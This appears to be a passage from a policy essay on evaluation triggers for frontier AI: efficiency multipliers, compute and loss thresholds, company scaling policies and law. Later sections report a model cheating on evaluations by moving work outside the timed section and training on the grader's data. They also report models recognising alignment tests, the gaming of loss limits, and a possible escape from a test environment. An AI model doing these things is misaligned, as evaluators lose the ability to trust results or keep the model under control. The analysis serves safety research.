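Another approach is to look for signs of unused ability in the pretrained model. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs*, showed models pairs of answers that differed in quality and recorded how often each model gave the better answer a higher probability. A pretrained model can do this even if it can't yet write a good answer itself. The test contained 28,683 pairs from medicine, law and finance, creative writing and complex instructions. Its results correlated at more than 0.9 with the same models' scores after post-training, whereas ordinary knowledge tests correlated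 only weakly with those scores. It also correctly predicted that a 4-billion-parameter model would overtake an older 7-billion-parameter one after RL. The test can rank models by their potential under known training methods, but it doesn't measure how far a new method would take any of them.

Trying RL on the model itself is more direct. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied RL to early checkpoints (copies of a model saved during pretraining). Checkpoints that solved more mathematics problems at least once in several attempts before RL generally also did better after it. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) reports that independent RL runs on the same pretrained model tend to fix the same problems, but that these problems differ from model to model. A developer should therefore learn more from a short trial of RL on the new model than from its experience with the previous one.

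It is less clear how far such a trial can predict a longer run. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits an S-shaped curve to the success rate, which rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off. The researchers measured success on 1,000 problems held out from the training collection, so the curve describes more practice on the same kind of task. In the experiments for *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), extrapolation was highly reliable up to twice the compute for mathematics and for average scores, but less so for coding and planning. Doubling is far less than the millionfold growth in RL compute that Ord estimated. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that scaling laws do not exist for arbitrary RL environments.

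*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) allows a rough comparison between RL and pretraining. It tests how well different methods predict the rest of a training run from its first part, against a baseline that assumes the last result will not change. One method, LC-PFN, had a 77% smaller error than the baseline on 16 pretraining runs, but only a 19% smaller error on the larger of two groups of RL runs. A second method did about as well on that group, but its error on the other group was 26% larger than the baseline's. Measuring the first part of an RL run therefore gives a developer only a vague idea of how it will end.

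### How large the first run may be

Once a developer has estimated the multiplier, it can calculate how much compute to use in the first run with the new method. Let C<sub>0</sub> be the compute of the previous run, s the largest increase in effective compute that the developer allows between evaluations, and m the multiplier. A new run of size C has an effective compute of mC, which must not exceed sC<sub>0</sub>. Therefore

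C ≤ s · C<sub>0</sub> / m

With s = 4, C<sub>0</sub> = 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and m = 10, the limit is 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The first run with the new method has to be smaller than the previous run, but at the limit it still advances the developer by a full step, which is a fourfold increase in effective compute. If m could be as high as 30, the limit falls to 1.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The table shows the effect of assuming the wrong multiplier.

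| Multiplier assumed | Largest run allowed (FLOP) | Increase if m is really 10 | Increase if m is really 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no allowance for the new method) | 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 40×, or 2.7 steps | 120×, or 3.5 steps |
| 10 | 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 4×, or 1 step | 12×, or 1.8 steps |
| 30 | 1.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 1.3×, or 0.2 steps | 4×, or 1 step |

A developer should assume the top of the plausible range for the multiplier instead of its best guess. If it assumes 30 and the true multiplier is 10, it loses some time on a small run but learns the true multiplier and can correct the next run. If it assumes 10 and the true multiplier is 30, it covers nearly two steps without an evaluation.

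If the multiplier grows with scale, the developer has to calculate the limit using the multiplier at the size of the new run. In the earlier example, the method gives 2× at 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and gains a factor of 1.26 with each tenfold increase in compute. The new run is then limited to about 8.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, where the multiplier reaches 4.9. A developer that used the 2× from its small tests would allow 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and effective compute would grow almost elevenfold instead of fourfold.

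The rule so far covers only pretraining. A developer that also has a new RL method can first test it on the previous pretrained model, so that it changes one thing at a time. It can then express the gain as a second multiplier and divide by that too. With 10× from pretraining and 5× from RL, the limit in the example falls to 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. The second multiplier is only approximate, because the new pretrained model may benefit more from the same RL than the old one did.

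Following the rule takes extra time and compute. Suppose a developer wants to train a model with 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, using a method that gives a constant 10× gain. It would first do runs of 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> and 1.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, which together use half as much compute as the final run. If the final run takes 120 days on the company's chips, the smaller ones take 12 and 48 days, plus time for post-training and evaluation after each. In return, the developer gets two intermediate models that it can study and, if they are safe, sell. The smaller runs add a lower percentage to the whole research budget than to the compute for the final run, because experiments already cost more than final training runs, according to work that Lourie and colleagues cite.

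Competition is probably a stronger reason to skip the smaller runs. A rival that goes straight to 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP with the same method gets its 40× increase at least two months earlier. Inside the company, researchers who trust their small tests may think an intermediate run will only confirm what they already know. They also strongly influence the limit, because they estimate m, and choosing 10 instead of 30 triples the size of the permitted run. The company can reduce the temptation to choose a low m by recording a range for it before anyone proposes a run size.

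### Testing during the run

A developer can start the large run and test checkpoints along the way instead of doing separate runs. This requires little extra training compute and lets the developer measure the efficiency gain on the actual model. In *No Second Run*, the main run averaged 56.8 on 22 benchmarks after 1 trillion tokens, slightly more than the second pilot had achieved after 3 trillion. The team could thus see a roughly threefold saving in training data when the main run was about 8% complete.

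Hillebrandt suggested pausing a run with a new algorithm early, such as at 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, and stopping if the model was already much better than the previous frontier model. This test would miss almost every real innovation. With a tenfold efficiency gain, a model trained with 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP performs like a model trained the old way with 10<sup>20</sup>, which is a millionth of the compute of a 10<sup>26</sup> frontier run. Comparing the new method with the old one at the same amount of compute would reveal the gain.

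His proposal to test more often as the model approaches the previous frontier is more useful, but with a large multiplier the model can get there in the first days of training. In the 120-day example, the model could match its predecessor on day 3, be one full step ahead on day 12 and two steps ahead on day 48. A developer that tested once a month would run its first test when effective compute was already ten times its day-3 level. If it tested on day 12 but kept training during a two-week evaluation, effective compute would be almost nine times the day-3 level by the time it had the results. The developer therefore has to schedule tests by effective compute instead of by date, and either pause training until the results arrive or start testing before the model reaches the limit.

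These are the earliest possible dates. A large model partway through training is usually less capable than a smaller one that has finished training with the same compute, partly because developers lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, which improves the result. A test of an unfinished model can therefore understate the capability the developer will soon have.

Light fine-tuning, a short period of further training on worked examples, gives a better measure of a checkpoint's progress. *No Second Run* fine-tuned copies of its checkpoints on about 6.3 billion tokens, roughly 0.05% of the pretraining data. Between 4.1 and 7 trillion tokens of pretraining, the average score of the fine-tuned copies rose from 65.3 to 66.8, while that of the pretrained model stayed near 61, which suggested that progress had stopped. Fine-tuning also changed the order of the checkpoints. The correlation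 between their ranks before and after fine-tuning was 0.80 among the earlier checkpoints and 0.44 among the later ones. The gains were small and the paper did not repeat the fine-tuning to measure random variation, but the procedure takes little enough compute for a developer to use at every stop. Adding a short trial of RL would bring the copy closer to the finished model.

Separate runs still have the advantage of producing a finished model, which staff can study for weeks before committing to a larger one. A half-finished run occupies expensive chips and is hard to abandon. A developer could use both methods by completing one run within the limit, then starting the large run and pausing for tests at each further fourfold increase in effective compute.

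## Which jumps the evaluation triggers catch

After measuring a new method's efficiency, a developer still needs a rule for when to stop and test the model. This rule, called an evaluation trigger, is based on a quantity the developer can measure or predict, such as training compute, pretraining loss or months since the last test. If a model's abilities jump while that quantity barely changes, the rule doesn't require a test.

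Two hypothetical cases help compare the triggers. In both, the developer's last model took 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train. In the efficiency case, the developer finds a pretraining method ten times more efficient and uses it in a new run of the same size. In the RL case, the developer goes back to the pretrained version of its last model and adds a new RL stage. This stage adds 3% to the training compute, about the upper limit for DeepSeek's R1-Zero run, and makes the model much better at reasoning.

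### Five triggers and two jumps

| Trigger | Efficiency case | RL case | When the developer finds out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw training compute, every 4× | No test | No test | Before training |
| Effective compute, every 4× | Test at 40% of the run, if the estimated multiplier is right | Depends on how the developer estimates it | Before training, for pretraining methods |
| Elapsed time, every six months | Test up to six months late | Test up to six months late | On a fixed date |
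| Pretraining loss | Test during the run | No test | During pretraining |
| Measured capability | Test | Test | Once there is a model or checkpoint to measure |

Raw compute is the worst trigger for catching these jumps. A rule that requires a test after every fourfold increase would not require one until this developer reached 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and both new models used far less. But outsiders can check raw compute against chips and hardware records without understanding the training method.

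Effective compute works well as a trigger in the efficiency case if the developer knows the multiplier. The new model passes the 4× mark when the run is 40% complete and finishes at 10×. But a developer that estimates the multiplier at 3 expects to finish at 3×, below the mark, so it schedules no test. The RL case has no single multiplier. DeepSeek's RL stage multiplied the AIME score by five but hardly improved software engineering, so the multiplier depends on which tasks the developer uses. If the developer estimates effective compute from pretraining loss, the RL stage adds only its 3% of compute.

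A calendar rule covers both cases because it applies whatever caused the jump. But a six-month interval leaves a jump untested for three months on average, and the amount of progress between tests depends on how fast scores are rising. When the best ECI score was growing by 8 points a year, a three-month interval allowed 2 points of progress. At 15 points a year, a six-month interval allows 7.5. At Anthropic's recent rate of 29 points a year on its own index, six months allows 14.5, nearly the gap between GPT-4o and o1 on that index.

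Loss gives an early warning in the efficiency case, because the new model matches its predecessor after about 10% of the run and, under the 2020 scaling law, finishes with a loss about 11% lower. In the RL case, the pretrained model is the same as before, so its loss cannot change. As Mowshowitz observed, OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so a trigger based on loss would have required almost no tests while reasoning models were arriving. The exception would have been GPT-4.5, which was a larger model.

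Measured capability is the only one of these quantities that responds directly to both jumps, but it is also the last to be available, since it requires a model to test. Epoch AI's uncertainty intervals are several points wide, so a trigger set at 2 points would often go off by chance, while one set at 10 points would miss many jumps.

The developer also has to choose which earlier model to compare against. Suppose a gain of 5 points on Anthropic's index triggers a full evaluation. Fable 5.1 scored 4.7 points more than Fable 5, and Fable 5.2 scored 4.8 more than Fable 5.1. If the developer compares each model with the one just before it, neither gain triggers a full evaluation, although the total gain is 9.5 points. The developer should instead compare each new model with the last one that had a full evaluation, whether the trigger is based on index score, compute or loss.

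### The companies' own rules

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all initially tied evaluations to increases in effective compute. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, called for an evaluation after every fourfold increase, including in the middle of a training run, and every three months. OpenAI's draft Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for evaluations after every twofold increase and after any major algorithmic breakthrough. In its Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate its models after every sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

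If effective compute grows 12× a year, as in the earlier example of a halt, OpenAI's multiple requires a test about every three months, Anthropic's every seven and Google DeepMind's every nine. In the efficiency case, the new model reaches OpenAI's multiple three times during the run and each of the others once.

The three-month intervals were meant to catch changes like the RL case. Anthropic's policy suggested tracking effective compute through measures such as loss on a test set, which reflects improvements in pretraining but not in what comes after it. The company had no good way to convert better fine-tuning or better tools into a multiple of compute, so it used a fixed time interval instead. OpenAI's mention of algorithmic breakthroughs is the only one of these early triggers that could require a test because of the method itself, before any measurement has changed. However, it covers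 only "major" breakthroughs. Magic's gain came from tens of changes, and a company could honestly say that none of them was a breakthrough.

After a year, Anthropic reviewed how well it had followed its own policy and reported that its latest evaluations had been three days late. In October 2024, a month after the first reasoning models came out, it extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six so that staff would not have to rush to draw out a model's full abilities. The change was reasonable for the quality of the tests, but it also doubled the time a capability jump could go undetected under the calendar rule.

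The review also covered the policy's safety buffer. The tests were supposed to give warning while a model was still a factor of six below the dangerous level in effective compute, which leaves room for one fourfold step. Anthropic admitted that its evaluations in one domain had not been designed to establish this buffer, and that its techniques could not confidently predict one. It considered the risk minimal because capability was then improving fairly smoothly with scale, but said it might need quantitative predictions later. Such predictions would matter in the efficiency case, where a tenfold gain exceeds the sixfold buffer. A model that passed every test could then have a successor beyond the dangerous level without any increase in compute.

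Later versions rely less on multiples of compute and more on judgements about capability. OpenAI's April 2025 revision covers every frontier model the company plans to release, internal agents that substantially extend the frontier, and incremental updates with unexpectedly large gains. The last category would include the RL case, but only if someone notices the gain. Google DeepMind's February 2025 version introduced alert thresholds, meant to warn that a model might reach a critical level before the next round of tests, and allowed more frequent tests if progress made the safety margin too small. Its September 2025 revision calls for a new assessment when an updated model has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better.

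Anthropic rewrote its policy completely in February 2026. The version in force since July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is organised around capability thresholds and published Risk Reports, which are meant to set out the overall risk from the company's models and whether the benefits justify it. A May revision refined the rules for updating these reports between their regular dates when an individual model's risks change. The company writes that it cannot yet say in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold, so in its recommendations for the industry it asks for a strong argument that the system is safe instead of a fixed list of tests.

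One of the thresholds deals with the speed of progress itself. Anthropic considers it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has accelerated dramatically. The second condition has two parts:

1. The company observes or expects twice the normal rate of progress in overall capabilities. "Normal" means both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without much help from AI.
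2. It is plausible that automated research caused much of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more compute, so that progress will probably accelerate further.

In Anthropic's example of the doubling, a normal year brings 3× more compute and 3× better algorithms, so effective compute grows 9×. Doubling that rate would fit two years of progress into one, for growth of 81×. If the tenfold gain of the efficiency case came on top of a normal year, the total would be 90×, which would satisfy the first part of the threshold. But if people had found the new method without much help from AI, the company would fail the second part and so miss the threshold, however capable the new model was. This makes sense for a rule about runaway research, but it means the rule cannot replace a trigger that responds to jumps of any origin.

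In November 2026 Anthropic declared that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares two of the company's documents. In an amended prospectus for its stock market listing, filed on 10 November, Anthropic explains that it based the decision on "what we expect from future models" and on the overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic says it does not think this model meets the threshold, though it is uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the system card is about a single model and the prospectus is about where the company's research is heading.

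A trigger based on a forecast can go off before the dangerous model exists, which no capability test can do, but it relies on the company's opinion. Anthropic had already said in February that it was becoming difficult to rule out an earlier version of this threshold with confidence, and that doing so required more subjective assessments than it would like. Nobody outside the company can calculate when the trigger should go off, even with the hardware records that would let them check a fourfold increase in compute.

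### Compute thresholds in law

Legal thresholds mostly determine which developers and models the law covers, and they only indirectly determine when anyone has to run a test.

According to Caputo, the EU AI Act has three ways to classify a general-purpose model as one with systemic risk. Evaluations can show that it has high-impact capabilities, the European Commission can decide that it does, or its training compute can exceed 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, which creates a presumption that it does. He expects the compute figure to matter more in practice than the word "presumption" suggests, because regulators with limited staff need a way to know where to look. The Act counts cumulative training compute, and its recitals include synthetic data and fine-tuning in that count, so RL counts too. But RL is only 3% of the total, so including it makes no difference.

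California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning and RL. Developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. Heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework and sending the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use, apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million.

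Neither of the two imagined jumps changes the developer's legal position. Its old model, trained with 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, was above the European threshold and below the Californian one, and so are both new models. In the efficiency case, the new model is as capable as one trained with 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP using the old method, which is five times the Californian threshold, but it is still not a frontier model under Californian law.

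Once a developer is covered in Europe, the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies may sign to show that they comply with the Act, sets rules for testing during development. Signatories carry out a full risk assessment before they put a model on the market and run lighter evaluations, which can be automated, at trigger points throughout the model's life. Each company defines its own trigger points, and the code suggests basing them on factors such as time, training compute, stages of development, inference compute and the tools available to the model. A company that chose stages of development would have to test after the new RL stage, while one that chose only training compute would not. The code is more flexible than a trigger based on a single multiple, but whether it covers a given jump depends on the trigger points each signatory has defined.

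In December, Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, which suggests that California's threshold is already too high. These included models that had advanced the frontier, and some had used far less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). backslashN, citing a later clarification, notes that the figure includes RL and other post-training. McCandlish said that much of the recent gain in capability had come from better algorithms, and that progress could speed up further without much larger training runs as AI took over more of the research. A threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> on its own could miss strong models, and he said it had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, outside the rules.

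Anthropic supported SB 53 and called its threshold a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP for large developers. McCandlish expects this threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes its training is more efficient and more of its models would newly fall under the rules. That makes the proposal more credible than one aimed mainly at rivals. He also accepts that disclosing the figures is a competitive disadvantage.

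Vladimir Nesov guesses that the exceptions include Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's largest models. He also gives a hypothetical example of how quickly a model can drop below a threshold. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and the methods found since then are about three times more efficient, a developer could now train an equally capable model with 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, right at the Californian threshold.

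David Sacks, formerly an AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOPs would impose costs on smaller developers and give the richest laboratories an advantage. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his estimate that leading models use about 100 times the threshold. McCandlish's statement, made four days after Sacks's remarks, puts most of Anthropic's 2026 models above the proposed threshold by less than a factor of ten. A lawmaker could reduce the separate worry about costs by keeping a revenue test like California's, but this would exempt a small team with a very efficient method.

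Such teams' training runs could also fall below the lower threshold. DeepSeek-V3 uses about 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to roughly 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Neither it nor DeepSeek-R1 would reach 10<sup>25</sup>. The run in which Magic matched a leading open model used less than one-sixtieth of the proposed threshold. Lowering the threshold from 10<sup>26</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP offsets one tenfold gain in efficiency, which takes about two years at 3× a year and one year at 10× a year.

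A compute threshold is therefore useful mainly for finding the developers that spend the most, and it needs regular revision even for that. McCandlish argues that regulators should also consider what a model can do and how much AI is accelerating research. EU law already allows the first, since the Commission can designate a model based on its capabilities. Caputo worries that this works only while a small, well-known group of companies produces all the leading models.

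### Pachocki's limit and Kaplan's reply

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a measure that tracks the result of pretraining instead of the resources it uses. He argues that new and surprising capabilities come mainly from better compression of text, which pretraining loss measures, and that this holds no matter how much of the development AI systems do.

Pachocki's proposal, quoted at length in Davidmanheim (2026), *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, has two parts. Developers would first agree how to evaluate models at the next level of loss, including how to attack one another's safety arguments, and have these norms ready by the time anyone uses such a model. They would also observe a common limit, which they could cross after reaching a milestone such as developing a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Further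 limits would follow. He expects today's methods of checking alignment to work less well as loss falls, and models to get better at recognising when someone is testing them.

Comparing loss across companies is the most obvious technical problem, and probably the easiest to solve. Loss is an average per token, and Anthropic's tokenizer splits text into more tokens than OpenAI's does. If two equally good models each have a total loss of 900 on the same passage, but one divides it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,500, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.60. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead removes the difference. In reply to Davidmanheim's objection, several OpenAI researchers said such an adjustment would not be hard, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could assemble a shared set of test texts without much trouble.

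Gaming is harder to deal with. A company could stay within a limit by making its model look worse at prediction than it is. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It could still be extremely capable, but its loss on ordinary text would be infinite because it assigns zero probability to some of the tokens in that text.

A developer could also use less obvious methods, such as mixing every prediction with 10% random guessing. This raises the loss, measured in natural logarithms, by up to 0.105, close to the whole fall in OpenAI's figures between February and November 2026, without changing the model's most likely token. An auditor who read the code would find this at once. Larsen and colleagues are more worried about changes that also have a legitimate purpose, such as training a model to predict several tokens at a time. They suggest that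 auditors inspect the algorithms and data, and briefly train the model to bring out any ability the company has hidden.

Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, says loss is very easy to game. Davidmanheim agrees that sabotage would be easy, but thinks most alternatives are even easier to manipulate. This seems right for benchmark scores, which a company can lower just by testing a model carelessly.

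Kaplan replied for Anthropic with loss figures of his own. He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. His main objection to basing a limit on it is that loss doesn't capture the effects of RL, so GPT-4o and o3 would have been on the same side of almost any limit. Pachocki had already pointed out this weakness and proposed limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", so the two disagree more about how much weight to give loss than about the facts.

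According to Lorica's summary, Kaplan is also concerned that a company barred from lowering its pretraining loss will put more effort into RL, which has alignment problems of its own. A limit on loss could therefore shift progress from pretraining to RL, where it is harder to measure and possibly more dangerous.

The incentive and gaming problems are much smaller if a fall in loss only obliges a company to run tests. Companies might redesign their training to avoid an indefinite halt, but few would do so to avoid a few weeks of evaluation. A limit also needs a condition for lifting it, and Stein-Perlman doubts that anyone will soon know how to get strong evidence that resuming is safe. Loss is therefore more convincing as one trigger among several than as the sole basis for an agreement.

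### A combination with a smaller gap

If a developer could use only two triggers, the best pair would be forecast effective compute and measured capability. The forecast is the only trigger that can warn of an efficiency gain before the run begins, and a capability score responds to RL. Raw compute adds nothing to this pair for a developer that knows its own methods, though it remains useful to outsiders who don't. A complete rule could require an evaluation whenever any one of these happens:

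1. The forecast for the next run puts effective compute at least four times above that of the last fully evaluated model, using the top of the plausible range for the multiplier.
2. The developer is about to introduce a new training stage, a new type of RL task or a much longer reasoning limit, or a new dataset that small runs suggest will matter.
3. Loss or capability, measured on checkpoints during training, has moved further from the last fully evaluated model than the plan allowed.
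4. A fixed time has passed, which the developer shortens when the trend steepens.

In the efficiency case, the first condition applies before training starts if the plausible range for the multiplier reaches 4 or more, even if the developer's best guess is only 3. The loss curve then shows early in the run whether the guess was right. In the RL case, the second condition applies before the new stage begins. It is OpenAI's old trigger for algorithmic breakthroughs with the word "major" removed, so nobody has to decide in advance how important a change is. If staff overlook the change, for example because it looks like a routine adjustment, the checkpoint scores should reveal it.

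Evaluators could manage the workload under this rule. At 12× growth a year, the first condition alone would require about two full evaluations a year. The second would require them constantly at a company with thousands of RL environments if every new environment needed a full evaluation. The European code's distinction between light and full evaluations helps because the company can run automated tests after each change and do a full evaluation only when those tests show an unexpected gain or a whole new stage begins.

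Capability tests also have to be frequent enough during the new RL stage, which adds so little compute that a schedule based on total compute might include no tests in it. Testing every 1,000 steps would give about ten tests in a run as long as DeepSeek's.

The triggers would still miss some jumps. A skill may appear between two checkpoints, or in a domain where the developer has no automated test, and then only the calendar rule would prompt an evaluation. Customers may also build better tools around a model months after its release. Measurements taken during training don't reflect that gain, so the calendar rule must also cover released models, tested with the best tools then available.

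The rule also depends on honest estimates from people who want the next run to go ahead. A researcher who puts the top of the range at 3.9 instead of 4 avoids the first condition. An outside auditor can check the small runs behind the estimate and compare last year's forecasts with the multipliers the company later measured. If the forecasts were too low several times in a row, the auditor can widen the range for the next run.

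## What evaluation can do once a model has jumped

Suppose that a trigger has worked, and a developer has a finished model far stronger than its last one waiting for evaluation. To absorb the jump, the developer needs five things:

1. tests hard enough to measure the new model;
2. a way to draw out the model's full abilities during the tests;
3. safeguards that can handle whatever abilities it finds;
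4. time to finish this work before people rely on the model;
5. the willingness to hold the model back if the results are bad or unclear.

In 2026 the leading companies and their outside evaluators had trouble with the first four, though Anthropic held back one model after a jump.

### Tests that are hard enough

Tests distinguish best between models that pass some tasks and fail others, so developers tend to choose tasks near the limit of their current models. After a jump, the next model may be able to complete most of them. Suppose that a model with a time horizon of h hours completes a task of t hours with probability 1/(1 + t/h), and that a test's ten hardest tasks each take 16 hours. On average, a model with a 16-hour horizon completes five of the ten, one with a 64-hour horizon completes eight, and one with a 256-hour horizon completes 9.4. The horizons of the last two models differ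 fourfold, but their average results differ by only 1.4 tasks, about as much as one model's result varies by chance.

In January, METR (2026) enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 and raised the number of tasks that take a human at least eight hours from 14 to 31, but by February it had too few long tasks to measure Claude Opus 4.6 precisely. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours, but the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the model could do nearly every task in the set, as Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. That interval covers more than a year of progress at METR's latest doubling time, so METR could not tell from this measurement whether the model was on the trend or far ahead of it.

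The next large gain exceeded the range that the test could measure reliably. In May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, METR put this model's horizon at "at least" 16 hours. A developer that used time horizons to plan its steps would have known that the model had reached the test's limit, but not how far it had exceeded it.

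METR published a harder set of tasks in November, six months after that warning. The set, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the strongest models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon still doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate it will reach a month of human work in roughly seven more months, so the new tasks may soon be too easy as well.

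Longer tasks are also harder to calibrate. Cotra notes that researchers have guessed the human times for long tasks more often than they have measured them. Timing three people on each of 50 week-long tasks would take 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work. Fithian recommended in October that people read time horizons together with diagnostic plots, which help show whether human time is a good measure of difficulty for AI. The November update includes its own diagnostics.

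The models did much worse on the open-ended tasks. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports. Models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. These results are some reassurance that AI cannot yet take over the parts of research that need judgement. But a success rate of zero gives little idea of how close the models are to succeeding, and training can raise success on a single skill very quickly once the first few attempts work.

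Companies' own tests have the same problem. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview includes a set of AI research tasks that once helped show that its models were not yet dangerous. Anthropic states several of the tasks' thresholds in hours of equivalent human work. The table gives the results for five of the tasks.

| Task | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview | Highest threshold |
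|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up low-level code | 190× | 399× | 300× (40 hours) |
| Speeding up language-model training | 34× | 52× | 4× (4–8 hours) |
| Forecasting a time series (error, lower is better) | 5.8 | 4.55 | 5.3 (40 hours) |
| Controlling a four-legged robot | 21.0 | 30.9 | 12 (4 hours) |
| Writing a compiler (complex tests passed) | 65.8% | 77.2% | 90% (40 hours) |

Mythos Preview passed the threshold on every task except the compiler one, so Anthropic stopped using these tasks to decide whether a model was close to automating its research. It relied instead on capability trends, which it calls noisy and backward-looking, and on the opinions of staff who had used the model, which it calls subjective.

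Other evaluators have had to use assumptions in place of missing measurements. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates how long a task the model can complete without written reasoning. GPT-6 Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, while GPT-5.5 did so on 4. To get even a rough estimate, the researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that the model would fail them all. The resulting estimate depends heavily on that assumption.

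### Drawing out a model's full abilities

Even a hard test underestimates a model's ability if the evaluators use the model badly, and after a jump nobody has much experience of using it well. METR first tries a new model on a small set of practice tasks to choose a scaffold (the software that gives the model tools and manages its steps) and to fix failures unrelated to ability. It then makes six attempts at each task in the main set, about 1,000 runs in all, and checks whether the model cheated or ran out of tokens.

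The choice of scaffold can matter as much as the choice of model. On Anthropic's low-level coding task, Claude Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speed-up with the standard scaffold and a 427-fold speed-up with an experimental one. The first result is just below the threshold for eight hours of human work, and the second is well above the threshold for 40 hours. The second result also exceeds the 399-fold speed-up that Mythos Preview achieved with the standard scaffold. A developer that tested Opus 4.6 only with the standard scaffold would have underestimated it, and would then have overestimated how much the next model improved on it.

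Bugs in testing can hide ability too. While evaluating Mythos Preview, Anthropic found that its testing system had been limiting models to 200,000 tokens of context (the text a model can work with at one time), even when they could use a million. It reran its tests of Opus 4.6 and updated the scores, and says the changes did not affect its earlier conclusions.

Cheating, by contrast, inflates the results. Mythos Preview cheated in two ways that Anthropic had not seen before in these tests. It moved the work outside the timed part of the program, and it trained its forecasting model on the data the grader would use. Anthropic excluded the affected runs, and people checked all the highest-scoring runs. The automatic checks had been designed around earlier models, so a stronger model might find a trick they miss.

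Some abilities appear only after people improve a model's scaffold, the tools built around it. In a survey of 18 Anthropic staff, one thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Four more thought there was an even chance that it could after three months of work on its scaffold. Anthropic suspects that these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the staff, as happened with the previous model. But if the four were right, an evaluation lasting a few weeks could end before the ability appeared.

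Models may also behave differently because they recognise a test. METR's *Measuring alignment eval tells* (2026), by Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor, used AI agents to examine 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. It found that recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because an environment looks fake or a task looks like a trap. A model with this ability could behave well in alignment tests but not elsewhere. The finding doesn't show that models do this, but it makes good results on alignment tests less convincing.

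### Safeguards made for a weaker model

Safeguards include classifiers that block dangerous requests, monitors that watch what a model does, and security that prevents theft of its parameters. Developers design and tune most of these on models they already have. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic could immediately apply the more robust biology classifiers it had recently developed, but it still had to develop the cybersecurity safeguards it wanted for models it would make generally available.

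Safety results from the last model may not carry over either. A weaker model may have done no harm because its harmful attempts failed, or because staff gave it little to do without supervision. Mythos Preview was the best-aligned model Anthropic had trained, by almost every measure the company had. But Anthropic judged the risk from misalignment to be higher than for earlier models, though still very low. Anthropic's staff used the model widely, often with more permissions and less supervision than they gave its predecessors.

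Suppose a new model takes a harmful action one-fifth as often per task as the old one. If people give it ten times as many tasks, and each harmful action does ten times as much damage, the expected harm is 20 times as great (10 × 10 / 5). A developer that compared only how often the models took harmful actions per task would conclude that the new model was safer.

Alignment doesn't always improve from one model to the next. Claude Mythos 5 behaved much worse in some respects than the models that followed it. Anthropic realised this only after releasing Mythos 5.

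### Testing is itself exposure

A test of dangerous abilities gives a model a difficult goal and good tools. Evaluators usually also turn off the model's safeguards, because these would hide most of what it can do. If the model then escapes the test environment, it is at its most dangerous.

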